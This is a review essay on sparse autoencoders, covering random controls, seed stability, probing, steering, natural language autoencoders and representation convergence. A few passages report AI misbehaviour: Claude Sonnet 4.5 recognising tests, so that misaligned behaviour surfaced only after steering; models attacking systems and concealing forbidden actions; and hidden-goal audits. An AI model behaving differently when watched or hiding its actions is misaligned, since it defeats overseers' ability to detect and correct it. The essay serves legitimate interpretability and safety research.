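If an SAE's scores reflect what a network has learned, they should fall when the network has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They replaced the weights with random numbers that had the same mean and variance, and trained TopK SAEs on the resulting activations. A language model then described 100 latents from each SAE and used the descriptions to identify the tokens that activated each latent.

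They also tried randomising everything except the trained token vectors and, separately, using the models' weights from before training. As a negative control, they gave the trained model a new random vector every time a token appeared, so that no token had a consistent representation.

In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the scores for trained and random weights overlapped, while the negative control scored close to chance. The trained and random scores were further apart in smaller models. This fits an earlier result from Bricken and colleagues, who found that interpretability scores differed between a trained one-layer model and a random one.

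The descriptions of the random networks' latents may have been accurate. Heap and colleagues suggest that an SAE may find sparse structure in a random network because most words are rare and the network still gives each word a consistent pattern of activations. The latents from trained and random networks differed mainly in how abstract they were. Latents in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens in trained models but stayed tied to one or a few tokens in random networks, and this didn't lower the usual scores.

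### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the language model alone and randomised parts of the SAE. Most of their tests used Gemma-2-2B and dictionaries of 73,728 latents. They compared ordinary SAEs with three baselines:

- The *frozen decoder* keeps its random starting directions throughout training.
- The *frozen encoder* keeps its random input weights, so training changes only the thresholds and the decoder.
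- The *soft-frozen decoder* can learn, but each direction must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

The closest baselines nearly matched fully trained SAEs. They scored 0.87 versus 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 versus 0.72 for detecting a concept from a single latent, and 0.73 versus 0.72 for changing one fact about a subject without disturbing others. The soft-frozen decoder's reconstructions explained 79% of the variance, compared with 85% for the fully trained SAE.

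Those close matches come mostly from the soft-frozen decoder, whose directions are less random than the name suggests. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a component of 0.6 along something it has learned. That is a large component, since two random directions in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.02. The fully frozen decoder explained only 58% of the variance and scored 0.57 to 0.62 on changing facts.

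The SAE with random decoder directions matched a trained SAE at detecting concepts, with both scoring 0.70 in one setting. Its encoder could still learn when each latent should fire, so a good score on this test is little evidence that the decoder is right. Even the version with a frozen encoder scored 0.65. With tens of thousands of latents to choose from, some will match a concept by chance.

Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on data with known features. They generated activations in 100 dimensions from 3,200 random directions, with about 20 active at a time, and gave each SAE the correct dictionary size and L0. When all features were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features (BatchTopK found 3 of the 3,200).

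When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others recovered only 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

This test is unusually hard because the data had only 100 dimensions, and the compressed-sensing formula K log(N/K) gives about 101 for these numbers, before multiplying by an unknown constant. For 160 active latents out of 73,728 in Gemma-2-2B, the formula gives about 980 dimensions, which is fewer than the model has. But the test's features were independent, unlike real features, and TopK's success when all features were equally common shows that the data contained enough information to find them. The test is good evidence that explained variance can't show whether an SAE has found the right features, but the 7% to 9% figure is weaker evidence about real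 language models.

### SAEs from different seeds

If sparsity singled out one set of features, an SAE's random initial weights shouldn't much affect which features it learns. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on the same data in the same order, changing only the random seed. They paired the latents of two SAEs and counted a pair as shared if the cosine similarity was at least 0.7 both between the latents' encoder weights and between their decoder weights.

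In Pythia-160M, two SAEs with about 32,000 latents shared 42% of them. In Llama 3 8B, SAEs with about 131,000 latents shared 30%. Longer training increased the overlap, but larger dictionaries reduced it. Even across nine Pythia SAEs, about 35% of latents appeared in only one.

Many of these unshared latents were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 out of 1. A single SAE is therefore likely to miss meaningful features that another would find. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE is a useful way to divide up activations, not a complete list of the features the model uses.

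Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2. They called a latent stable if at least 95% of the other runs had a similar direction, and unstable if at most 5% did. About 52% of latents were stable and 10% unstable. Their standard is looser than Paulo and Belrose's because it compares only decoder directions and lets several latents match the same one.

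Removing unstable latents harmed reconstruction and next-word prediction less than removing stable ones, even when four times as many unstable latents were removed to compensate for their firing less often. Descriptions of unstable latents also tended to be about spelling and punctuation, and 38.9% of these descriptions contained the word "substring", compared with 11.3% for stable latents.

As a group, though, the unstable latents lay in much the same subspace from run to run. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with synthetic data in which 20 of 100 features lay in a single plane. SAEs found the other 80 features reliably, but a latent in the plane reappeared in only about a quarter of runs. Some of the disagreement between seeds may therefore come from different choices of axes in a shared subspace, as researchers who favour blocks would expect. Even after 10 billion tokens of training,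 about 8% of the GPT-2 latents were still unstable.

### How defenders reply

Some of the worst results come from particular designs. Gerasimov and colleagues compared several on the same layer of GPT-2.

| SAE | Average active latents | Variance explained | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 91 | 85.6% | 76.4% | 0.6% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 49.9% | 11.8% |
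| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 60.2% | 3.8% |

JumpReLU explained as much variance as the denser TopK SAE and had about a third as many unstable latents. The original ReLU design was the most stable, although it needed 91 active latents to reconstruct about as well as TopK did with 32.

Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents from several SAE runs, removed near-duplicates and initialized a new SAE with the latents that reappeared most often. After brief training, the new SAE reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary SAE and did about as well on SAEBench. Cui and colleagues made latents easier to interpret by giving less weight to errors in the most polysemantic dimensions.

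These improvements don't yet solve the problem. TopK was the least stable design on GPT-2 but by far the best at recovering known features in Korznikov and colleagues' test, so the best SAE differs between the two measures.

A better choice of L0 would address another objection. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's method measures how strongly latents that should be inactive still line up with ordinary activations. Latents that mix several features line up with more inputs, so the score should be lowest at the right L0. In their test with 50 features, the score was lowest at the true L0 of 11. In Gemma-2-2B, the L0 chosen this way was about the same as the one that gave the best results on detecting concepts. They conclude that most SAEs in use have too low an L0. But raising L0 made TopK SAEs less stable in both seed studies, and it doesn't remove the incentive for absorption.

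Defenders can also point out that the random controls mostly discredit the scores rather than the SAEs, since an SAE could find real features even if a bad one scores about as well. Korznikov and colleagues likewise describe their results as a critique of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not a verdict on the method. Other measures, such as the stability of latents, better distinguish trained networks from random ones. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a randomly initialised GPT-2, the share of stable latents collapsed, although the latents could still get high interpretability scores. This is the best evidence from these controls that SAEs pick up something a network has learned, but it doesn't show that each stable latent is a unit the network uses.

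### What would settle it

There is still no test on a network that is large enough to resemble a language model and whose features are known in advance. Synthetic activations are only a partial substitute. They can include nested features, correlated features and a long tail of rare ones, and Korznikov and colleagues have also used SynthSAEBench, a benchmark with correlated features. But whoever generates the data has already assumed that activations are sums of sparse directions, which is part of the dispute.

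Small trained networks with known features already exist, such as the transformer that adds numbers by representing them on circles. A larger version could be a language model trained on text generated by a program with thousands of known variables, some nested inside others and some very rare. Researchers would first have to intervene on the network to confirm which variables it uses, since it might solve the task differently from the program. They could then train SAEs from several seeds, with frozen random SAEs as controls, and check separately whether the latents have the right directions and whether they fire at the right times.

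The test could also show why an SAE failed. Researchers could build a dictionary from the confirmed features, find the best sparse code for each activation and compare the dictionary's loss with the trained SAE's. If the dictionary's loss were higher, the objective would be at fault, and a better encoder or longer training wouldn't help. If it were lower, sparsity would have favoured the right features, but the encoder or the training would have failed to find them.

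## Do the extracted features help with practical tasks?

Researchers can check whether a sparse autoencoder's latents are useful, even though they don't yet have a complete list of a language model's real features to compare them against. If a decomposition captures what a network uses, it should help people detect, predict or change what the network does. To justify the effort of training the autoencoder, it should also do this better than methods that take less work.

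### Detecting a known concept

The usual low-compute method is a *linear probe*, a classifier that multiplies each number in an activation by a learned weight and adds up the results. Training one requires labelled examples, such as headlines that did and didn't make the front page. An SAE probe does the same with a few latents instead of the raw activation. A probe with thousands of inputs can easily pick up accidental patterns when examples are scarce, so a small set of meaningful latents might generalise better.

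Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, 2025) tested this on 113 yes-or-no classification datasets, mainly with the language model Gemma-2-9B. For each dataset, they picked the 16 or 128 latents whose average activation differed most between the two classes and trained a classifier on them. They compared this classifier with five standard methods that use the raw activation, including a linear probe and a small neural network. They scored each method by the chance that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.

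Kantamneni and colleagues asked whether adding SAE probes to practitioners' existing methods would improve their results. They did not try many SAEs and report the best test score, since that would produce some wins by luck. Suppose a linear probe scores 0.91 on validation data and an SAE probe scores 0.92, so a practitioner chooses the SAE probe. If the linear probe then scores 0.90 on the test data and the SAE probe scores 0.89, having the SAE probe as an option has lowered the practitioner's test score by 0.01.

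With plenty of balanced data, SAE probes had the best validation scores on 14 of the 113 datasets, and adding them slightly lowered the average test score. Kantamneni and colleagues expected SAEs to do better in harder conditions. They cut the training data to as few as two examples, varied the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%, and flipped up to half of the training labels. SAE probes gave no meaningful average improvement at any setting. They also often did worse than linear probes on eight datasets where the test examples differed from the training examples, such as by being in another language.

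Irrelevant latents caused part of that last problem. A probe for the phrase "living room" used eight latents, one of which responded to living rooms and another to materials for scientific experiments. Keeping only the most relevant latent raised the score on the altered test by 0.024. But in general, probes with more latents did better, and so did SAEs with a higher L0. The L0 result fits Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's claim that most SAEs have an L0 that is too low, but it could also mean that less sparse SAEs discard less information.

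Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran a similar test in 2025 on a safety task, detecting whether a user intends harm. They trained probes on 4,046 prompts. Some included jailbreaks, text designed to get past a model's refusals, and others contained a harmful request but asked for something innocent, such as the number of words in the request. The final test used datasets and jailbreaks that were not in the training data.

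Linear probes were almost perfect, even on the unfamiliar prompts. No single SAE latent could fit even the training data. A combination of about 20 could, but it did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar prompts. Fine-tuning the SAE on chat data closed only about half the gap.

One possible reason is that the model has no single feature for harmful intent. The SAE could then be working as intended, while the linear probe combines many features. But a linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstruction also did significantly worse on the unfamiliar prompts than one trained on the original activation, so the SAE had lost some of the information needed for the task.

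### The cost of reconstruction error

The language model needs some of the lost information too. To measure how much, researchers replace its activations with the SAE's reconstructions, run the rest of the model as usual and see how far the loss on next-token prediction rises. They often report the result as a fraction, which *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) defines as

loss recovered = (L₀ − L_SAE) / (L₀ − L),

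where L is the model's normal loss, L_SAE is its loss with the reconstruction, and L₀ is its loss with the activation set to zero. Setting an activation to zero can damage a model so badly that even a poor reconstruction looks good by comparison.

The rise in loss is easier to judge when converted into training compute, by finding a smaller model with the same loss and checking how much compute it took to train. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives recent figures for nine models, including four from the Pythia family. The Pythia models were all trained on the same text, so their training compute is roughly proportional to their size.

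1. Pythia-6.9B, which has 6.9 billion parameters, has a loss of 2.967.
2. Using the SAE's reconstructions adds 0.238, for a total of 3.205.
3. Pythia-1.4B has a loss of 3.190 without an SAE, which is slightly better.
4. Pythia-1.4B took about 1.4/6.9, or 20%, of the compute.

Using the reconstructions therefore cancels the benefit of about four-fifths of the larger model's training compute. If setting the activation to zero raised the loss to 10, the "loss recovered" would be (10 − 3.205)/(10 − 2.967), or 97%.

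Drawing straight lines between neighbouring models on a plot of loss against the logarithm of size gives rough estimates for the other Pythia models.

| Model | Normal loss | Loss with SAE | Size of an ordinary model with that loss | Share of the original compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 3.95 | 4.11 | 130 million | 80% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 3.19 | 3.30 | 1.0 billion | 74% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 2.97 | 3.20 | 1.3 billion | 19% |

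In a larger model, the same rise in loss cancels the gains from a larger amount of compute. Going from 160 million to 1.4 billion parameters lowered the loss by 0.76, but the next fivefold increase lowered it by only 0.22.

Pythia-6.9B had the largest rise in loss of the nine models. Gemma-2-9B's loss rose by only 0.080, but that is still more than a third of the difference in loss between it and Gemma-2-2B. Adding back the activations' main direction of variation when an SAE had left it out reduced the rise by 44% in Qwen-2.5-7B, but by no more than 11% in any other model.

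However, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, by the researchers who ran the 113-dataset study, warns that reconstruction error may be a poor guide to an SAE's performance on practical tasks.

### Changing what a model does

People also use SAEs for *steering*, which means adding a latent's direction to the residual stream to push the model towards a concept. The new activation is

x + αmv,

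where v is the latent's direction, m is a typical scale for it, such as its maximum activation, and α is a chosen strength. Steering with a "cake" latent should make a model mention cake when someone asks about its favourite food. If α is too large, the model may ignore the question or produce nonsense.

The benchmark AxBench has a language model rate each answer from 0 to 2 on whether it expresses the concept (C), follows the instruction (I) and reads fluently (F). The score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, 3/(1/C + 1/I + 1/F). Ratings of 2, 1 and 1 give 1.2, and a 0 on any of them makes the score 0, so an answer that expresses the concept but ignores the instruction scores 0. Smith and colleagues count the paper that introduced AxBench among the negative results for sparse autoencoders.

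In *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) used AxBench to test whether SAEs with more interpretable latents are better for steering. They trained 90 SAEs on three language models, using five designs and six levels of sparsity. They scored interpretability by how well a language model's description of a latent predicts which passages activate it. Average steering scores were only 0.13 to 0.17 out of 2.

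In pairwise comparisons, the SAE with the higher interpretability score also steered better about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. This corresponds to a Kendall's τ of 0.298, which is the share of pairs where the two rankings agree minus the share where they disagree. The link was strongest for the sparsest SAEs (τ = 0.54) and disappeared in those with more than 500 active latents.

Wang and colleagues suspected that latents with little effect on the output were obscuring a stronger link between interpretability and steering. They amplified each latent, measured how much this changed the model's confidence in its most likely next token, and kept the latents that caused large changes. Steering scores at least doubled, to between 0.29 and 0.40, though some of that gain may come from testing several groups of latents for each SAE and keeping the best. But τ fell to 0.08, which is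 statistically indistinguishable from zero, so with the selected latents, interpretability scores no longer helped predict which SAE would steer best.

This makes sense because the interpretability score depends on what activates a latent, while steering depends on what the latent does to the output. The two can be quite different, as they were for the neuron that contributes "John". In May 2026, Anthropic reported that a feature's connections to later parts of the network predict whether it will steer behaviour.

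SAEs also failed to beat a much simpler method in a real safety test. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 found no misaligned behaviour, apparently because the model could often tell that it was being tested. When researchers subtracted a direction for this awareness, the measured rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. The best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts. Shone and Dunlap found that individual neurons can also steer a model about as well as trained methods.

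### Finding what nobody was looking for

All these tests start with a concept someone has already chosen. Defenders of SAEs reply that this is the wrong way to use them, because their main advantage over probes is finding concepts nobody thought to look for. *Position* (2025) recommends this use in its subtitle, "Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns".

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, credits SAEs with helping researchers discover that models plan ahead and represent whether they know facts about a particular person or thing. SAEs also helped in an audit where one group of researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal and other researchers had to find it.

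While looking at SAE latents in their study of harmful intent, Smith and colleagues also discovered that the harmful and harmless prompts differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets. They fixed the data before the main comparison. Without this fix, the linear probes might have learned to detect brackets, so the SAE may have contributed to the probes' success.

Simpler methods can also make discoveries. Kantamneni and colleagues also used SAEs to find misleading patterns and poor-quality data, but ordinary probes gave similar results. In the hidden-goal audit, searching the training data by meaning was a good alternative to SAEs. SAEs have a better record at discovery than at detection or steering, but a discovery is only evidence that they are useful if simpler methods would have missed it or taken much longer.

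### Why two companies changed priorities

The DeepMind team spent much of 2024 on SAEs, judging progress mainly by how well the SAEs reconstructed activations at a given sparsity. The team later concluded that it had learned little from this about what SAEs could do, and would have learned faster from practical tasks. Smith and colleagues didn't consider any single negative result decisive, including their own. They argued that if SAEs were a major advance, convincing tasks where they beat simple methods shouldn't be so hard to find. The team made basic SAE research a lower priority but kept using SAEs for jobs such as investigating strange behaviour.

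Anthropic's reasons were different. In December 2026, Lindsey explained that the interpretability team is increasingly needed for present-day safety work. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so reading what a model writes may catch fewer issues. Models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and the team helps investigate why.

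Lindsey also wrote that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating activations into text is proving tractable. Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that do this, although the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defence. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes using one such tool, the natural language autoencoder, in an audit of Claude Opus 4.6.

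Another recent tool is the *Jacobian lens*, or J-lens, which reads out the concepts a model represents at its intermediate layers. A Jacobian records how small changes in one set of numbers affect another. The J-lens averages Jacobians over many token positions to get one linear map for each layer, so it needs no sparse dictionary. In October 2026, Anthropic described an improved version that groups similar activations and mostly ignores groups that give poor readings. This version showed the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably.

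Neither company has abandoned SAEs. In June 2026, Anthropic published work from its Fellows Program on a new variant, the turn-averaged SAE. Anthropic's change of priorities is also weaker evidence against SAEs than DeepMind's, because it had as much to do with urgent safety problems as with the limits of decomposition.

### A fair test

A fair comparison of SAEs, neurons, blocks and sparse-weight networks would need a task that none of them was designed around. Hidden-behaviour audits are a good candidate. One team would train many small, secret behaviours into a model. Other people or AI agents would then try to name each behaviour, predict which new prompts trigger it, and remove it without damaging anything else.

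Every auditor would have the ordinary tools, including prompting, probes and searches of the training data. Some would also get an SAE, a set of labelled neurons or a block-sparse featurizer for the same model. Others would get a sham SAE with random directions and automatically written labels, because Korznikov and colleagues showed that partly random SAEs can score well. As in the study of 113 datasets, the main result would be how much each tool improves on the ordinary tools alone.

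Sparse-weight networks need a separate comparison because sparse training produces a different network. Researchers could train a sparse and a dense network to the same loss on the same text, give both the same hidden behaviours and compare how often auditors succeed. They would also have to report how much extra compute sparse training takes. For SAEs and blocks, they would report the compute used to train the dictionary and the compute equivalent of the reconstruction error.

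The choice of behaviours could easily favour one method. A behaviour triggered by a rare two-word phrase would be hard to find from single neurons, while one that depends on a temperature or a date might be spread over many SAE latents. The test should include both kinds, as well as behaviours that are almost always active, which are difficult for any method that relies on sparsity.

It would also need to be large. Reliably distinguishing a tool that succeeds in 60% of audits from one that succeeds in 45% takes about 170 audits with each tool. That would be slow and expensive with human auditors, but AI agents could do most of the auditing.

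## Must structured representations match human concepts?

An auditor who finds a hidden behaviour has to describe it in words, and most tests of features also require a description. That requirement is fair only if structured representations correspond to ideas that people can name. Networks use circles for modular addition, so structured representations needn't match the ideas people learn at school.

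People who disagree about whether structured representations must match human concepts are often defending different claims. The most optimistic is that networks' representations converge on human concepts as the networks improve. A weaker claim is that the representations can differ from human concepts, but people can learn them. The pessimistic claim is that some representations can never be described briefly. Each claim could be true of a different part of the same network.

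### Natural latents

The *natural abstraction* idea is that very different minds studying the same environment tend to arrive at the same concepts. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) formalizes this idea. In its setup, two observers, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, but explain them with different internal variables. The problem is to determine when Alice can be sure that her variable Λ is a function of Bob's, whatever variable he uses.

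The answer is that Λ must have two properties.

- *Mediation*: for anyone who knows Λ, X₁ gives no further information about X₂. In symbols, P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ).
- *Redundancy*: X₁ alone is enough to work out Λ, and so is X₂ alone.

The temperature of a gas at equilibrium has both properties, at least approximately. Measuring either of two well-separated regions gives the same temperature. Once you know the temperature, you can learn almost nothing more about one region from the positions and speeds of the molecules in the other.

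Bob's variable must account for the whole connection between X₁ and X₂, so it must capture everything the two parts share. Redundancy makes Alice's variable, Λ, something they share, so Bob's variable must determine Λ. Redundancy is the weakest condition that guarantees this, because Bob could use either X₁ or X₂ as his variable, and Λ would have to follow from whichever he used.

The result also holds approximately when its conditions are met with small errors. Suppose someone flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000 and notes whether heads or tails came up more often in each. The two batches almost always have the same majority, and seeing one batch leaves about 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the other. Because the batches are related only through the coin's bias, the theorem guarantees that someone who knows the bias has at most 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits,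 of uncertainty about the majority, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin flip.

The theorem guarantees translation only when the observers make the same predictions, agree on how to divide the world into X₁ and X₂, and each have variables that fully explain the connection between the two. Many pairs of observations have no natural latent. Bob's variable may also determine Λ through a very complicated function, so the theorem doesn't imply that a network stores temperature as a direction, a sparse latent or anything else a researcher could easily find. And a quantity can meet both conditions for a natural latent without anybody having named it, so even minds that converge could share concepts that people don't yet have.

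### The Platonic representation hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024) argues that networks trained with different objectives, and even on different kinds of data, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's cave, because the paper treats images and text as shadows of the same world.

The main test in "The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" compares which inputs each network places close together. For each captioned picture in a collection, the test finds the ten most similar pictures according to a vision model and the ten most similar captions according to a language model. If three items appear in both lists, the score is 0.3, and the final score is the average over the collection. Language models that were better at predicting text scored higher when compared with vision models. Among 78 vision models, those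 that did well on more tasks were also more similar to one another.

Huh and colleagues suggest three reasons why different networks might learn similar representations. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few. A larger network is more likely to be able to express the best representation. Deep networks also tend to find simple solutions, which further narrows the range of representations they learn.

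However, two networks could share a structure that no person has thought of, so agreement between networks doesn't show that they agree with people. Some of the agreement may also come from human choices, because the networks learned from photographs people chose to take and sentences people chose to write. Human choices may also explain some of the tidiness of the Picbreeder networks.

*A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) connects the hypothesis to sparsity. Like the hypothesis, dictionary methods assume that observations come from a shared set of hidden variables, but they also assume that only a few are active at a time. Neighbour scores can't test this second assumption, because rotating a network's activations leaves the distances between them unchanged, so a sparse code and a dense one can have exactly the same neighbours.

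### How much do the networks share?

Part of the apparent convergence came from how researchers measured it. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that similarity scores can rise with network size even when the two representations are unrelated.

Wider networks can get higher similarity scores by chance. The chance level of centred kernel alignment (CKA), a common score that compares all pairs of inputs at once, grows roughly with the number of dimensions divided by the number of inputs. Deeper networks also have more chances to match by luck, because researchers usually report the best match between any two layers. A 24-layer vision model has 288 pairs of layers with a 12-layer language model and 960 with a 40-layer one.

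Gröger and colleagues corrected for both by shuffling the captions, so that they belonged to the wrong pictures, and repeating the whole search many times. They took the level that only about 5% of shuffled scores exceed as the new zero:

corrected score = (observed − threshold) / (1 − threshold),

with any negative result set to zero. A raw score of 0.40 with a threshold of 0.25 becomes 0.20. After this correction, the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while for the neighbour score it stayed near 0.85. They conclude that networks increasingly agree on which inputs are neighbours, but not on the distances between them.

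Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) argue in *Back into Plato's Cave* that even the models' nearest neighbours match only coarsely. The original test used 1,024 captioned pictures, so two models could share a nearest neighbour because the collection contained nothing closer. With 15 million candidates, for a picture of a car, a vision model's nearest neighbour might be a car in the same pose, while a language model's might be a caption about the same make of car.

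The agreement between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008 as the collection grew. Two vision models or two language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the larger collections. When the neighbourhood was always 1% of the collection, the agreement between vision and language stayed stable, which suggests that the models share broad categories. More detailed captions helped only up to about 100 to 250 words.

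Vision and language models seem to share some finer structure. Koepke and colleagues compared how models order images within a single category and found that agreement between vision and language models was 77% to 85% as high as agreement between vision models.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that these studies disagree partly because their tests differ in strictness. Correcting for a search over all layers can remove a trend. When they compared fixed layers instead, corrected CKA still tended to rise with the size of the language model, so they consider global convergence an open question. They also note that ten neighbours cover a much smaller distance in a larger collection, which explains at least part of the fall. That is a fair description of the test, but the fall still counts against the strongest version of the hypothesis, because identical representations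 would agree at every distance.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) distinguishes shared relations from shared distances. It finds convergence in neighbours and in *minimum spanning trees*, which connect all the inputs with the shortest total length. But Shi and colleagues found that about 88% of the tree connections shared by vision and language models join an input to its nearest neighbour, so the trees add little independent evidence.

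Philosophers have a different objection. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that representations align but finds no good reason to posit a Platonic reality for them to converge on. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that matching patterns don't establish what a representation is about, and that a stronger hypothesis would need to consider how a network uses the representation in a task. Interpretability researchers ablate features rather than only inspect them for the same reason.

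### Teaching people a machine's concepts

If networks have useful concepts that people lack, people might be able to learn them. The best-known test of this used AlphaZero, a chess program that learned only by playing against itself. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) extracted concepts from its activations and kept those that another network could learn from examples and that didn't seem to appear in human games.

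Four top grandmasters then tried to solve positions that illustrated the concepts, studied AlphaZero's choices, and tried new positions. All four did better on the new positions. The teaching relied on examples, so people may be able to learn a concept that has no name.

Four players is a very small sample, though, and they were among the people best prepared to learn a new idea in chess. Some of the improvement could also come from getting used to AlphaZero's style of play. A comparison group that studied its moves in unrelated positions would help separate that effect from learning the concept. Finding the right move also doesn't show that a player represents the position as AlphaZero does.

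John Hewitt, Robert Geirhos and Been Kim proposed in 2025 that people should coin new words for model concepts that don't match human ones. In their experiments, they added new words to a language model's vocabulary and trained only the vectors for those words, using examples of what each word meant. One word controlled the length of the model's answers, and another made the answers more varied.

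In follow-up experiments, a model described its new words in ordinary language. The researchers tested the descriptions by putting them in the prompt in place of the new words and checking whether they had the same effect. Some descriptions contained ordinary words that seemed to people unrelated to the concept but produced similar behaviour in the model. This is a useful way to communicate with a model, but the researchers mostly chose concepts that people already understood, such as length and flattery. Nobody has yet shown that people can learn to use a word for a concept that only the machine had.

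### How scoring favours features with names

Most research on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) tests whether a latent has a name rather than whether a person could learn it. The usual score measures how well a language model's one-sentence description of a latent predicts where the latent is active in new text. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* points out that this makes it hard to separate the quality of the description from the interpretability of the latent. A low score may mean that the language model missed the pattern, that one sentence wasn't enough to describe it, or that there was no pattern.

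A neuron in a network that adds modulo 113 might follow a circle on which each step from one number to the next is 35/113 of a full turn, and be most active at the top, where zero lies. The numbers that activate it most strongly would be 0, 42, 71, 84 and 29. A describer would probably call this list random, and the neuron would score badly. But the rule is short and exact. The neuron is most active when 35 times the number is close to a multiple of 113.

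Researchers who use these scores to choose between methods will tend to favor those that find features with familiar names. Dalili and Mahdavi's blocks, for example, scored lower than single latents. Conversely, latents from random networks can score well, because a latent that responds to a single word is easy to describe. A concept bottleneck builds the preference for named concepts into the network itself.

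One alternative is to show a judge several passages that activate a latent and one that doesn't, and ask which is the odd one out. Colin and colleagues used a similar task with images. The judge doesn't have to describe the pattern, but still has to notice what the examples have in common. Given 0, 42, 50, 71 and 84, hardly anyone would pick out 50, although it lies almost exactly opposite the others on the circle.

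### Forcing activations through English

Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) are the extreme case of preferring human concepts, because they must encode everything they preserve about an activation as text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that English replaces the learned dictionary of an SAE, whose latents people describe after training.

The version Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced in May 2026 has two parts, both made from copies of the language model under study.

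1. The *verbaliser* receives one activation h in place of a word's vector and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens.
2. The *reconstructor* reads only the description and produces an estimate ĥ of the activation.
3. Reinforcement learning rewards the verbaliser for descriptions that make ‖h − ĥ‖² small. At the same time, ordinary training makes the reconstructor's estimates more accurate.

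The researchers measure success as the fraction of variance explained. They divide the average squared error by the activations' average squared distance from their mean, then subtract the result from 1. Always guessing the mean scores 0 and a perfect reconstruction scores 1.

The reconstruction reward doesn't require the descriptions to be readable. Their readability comes mainly from an earlier training stage, in which Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and listed what a language model would probably be "thinking about" at the end of each one, and both parts trained on these lists. The score was 0.3 to 0.4 after this stage and 0.6 to 0.8 after the main training. In early experiments without this stage, some runs produced garbled text while the reconstructions kept improving.

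### What NLAs gain

An NLA can point researchers to a possibility they hadn't thought to check. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian well before the answer began, even before the prompt gave any plausible clue. This led the researchers to faulty training data, in which somebody had translated the prompts into English but left the answers in the original language.

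The descriptions can also be used to test cause and effect. When Claude was about to write the second line of a rhyming couplet, the description mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and changed related words to match. They then ran the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the results to Claude's activation. Claude ended the line with a suitable new rhyme only about half the time.

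A second test is more convincing because the edit didn't mention the new answer. A user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and Claude usually gave an even number. Changing "rewarded" to "penalised" in the description made Claude give odd numbers more often.

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested whether descriptions can reveal information a model has but can't or won't report. They asked Qwen3-8B to guess a blogger's age, the period of a book or the native language of an essay's author. With nearly every wording of the question, it did better when given natural language autoencoder (NLA) descriptions of a few of its own activations than when given the text. The much stronger Claude Opus 4.8 did far better from the text alone, so a test like this has to suit the model.

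NLAs can also describe the result of simple arithmetic on activations. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) applied them to analogies such as "king minus man plus woman". The descriptions mostly named the target word and rarely mentioned the subtracted one.

### What the words may leave out

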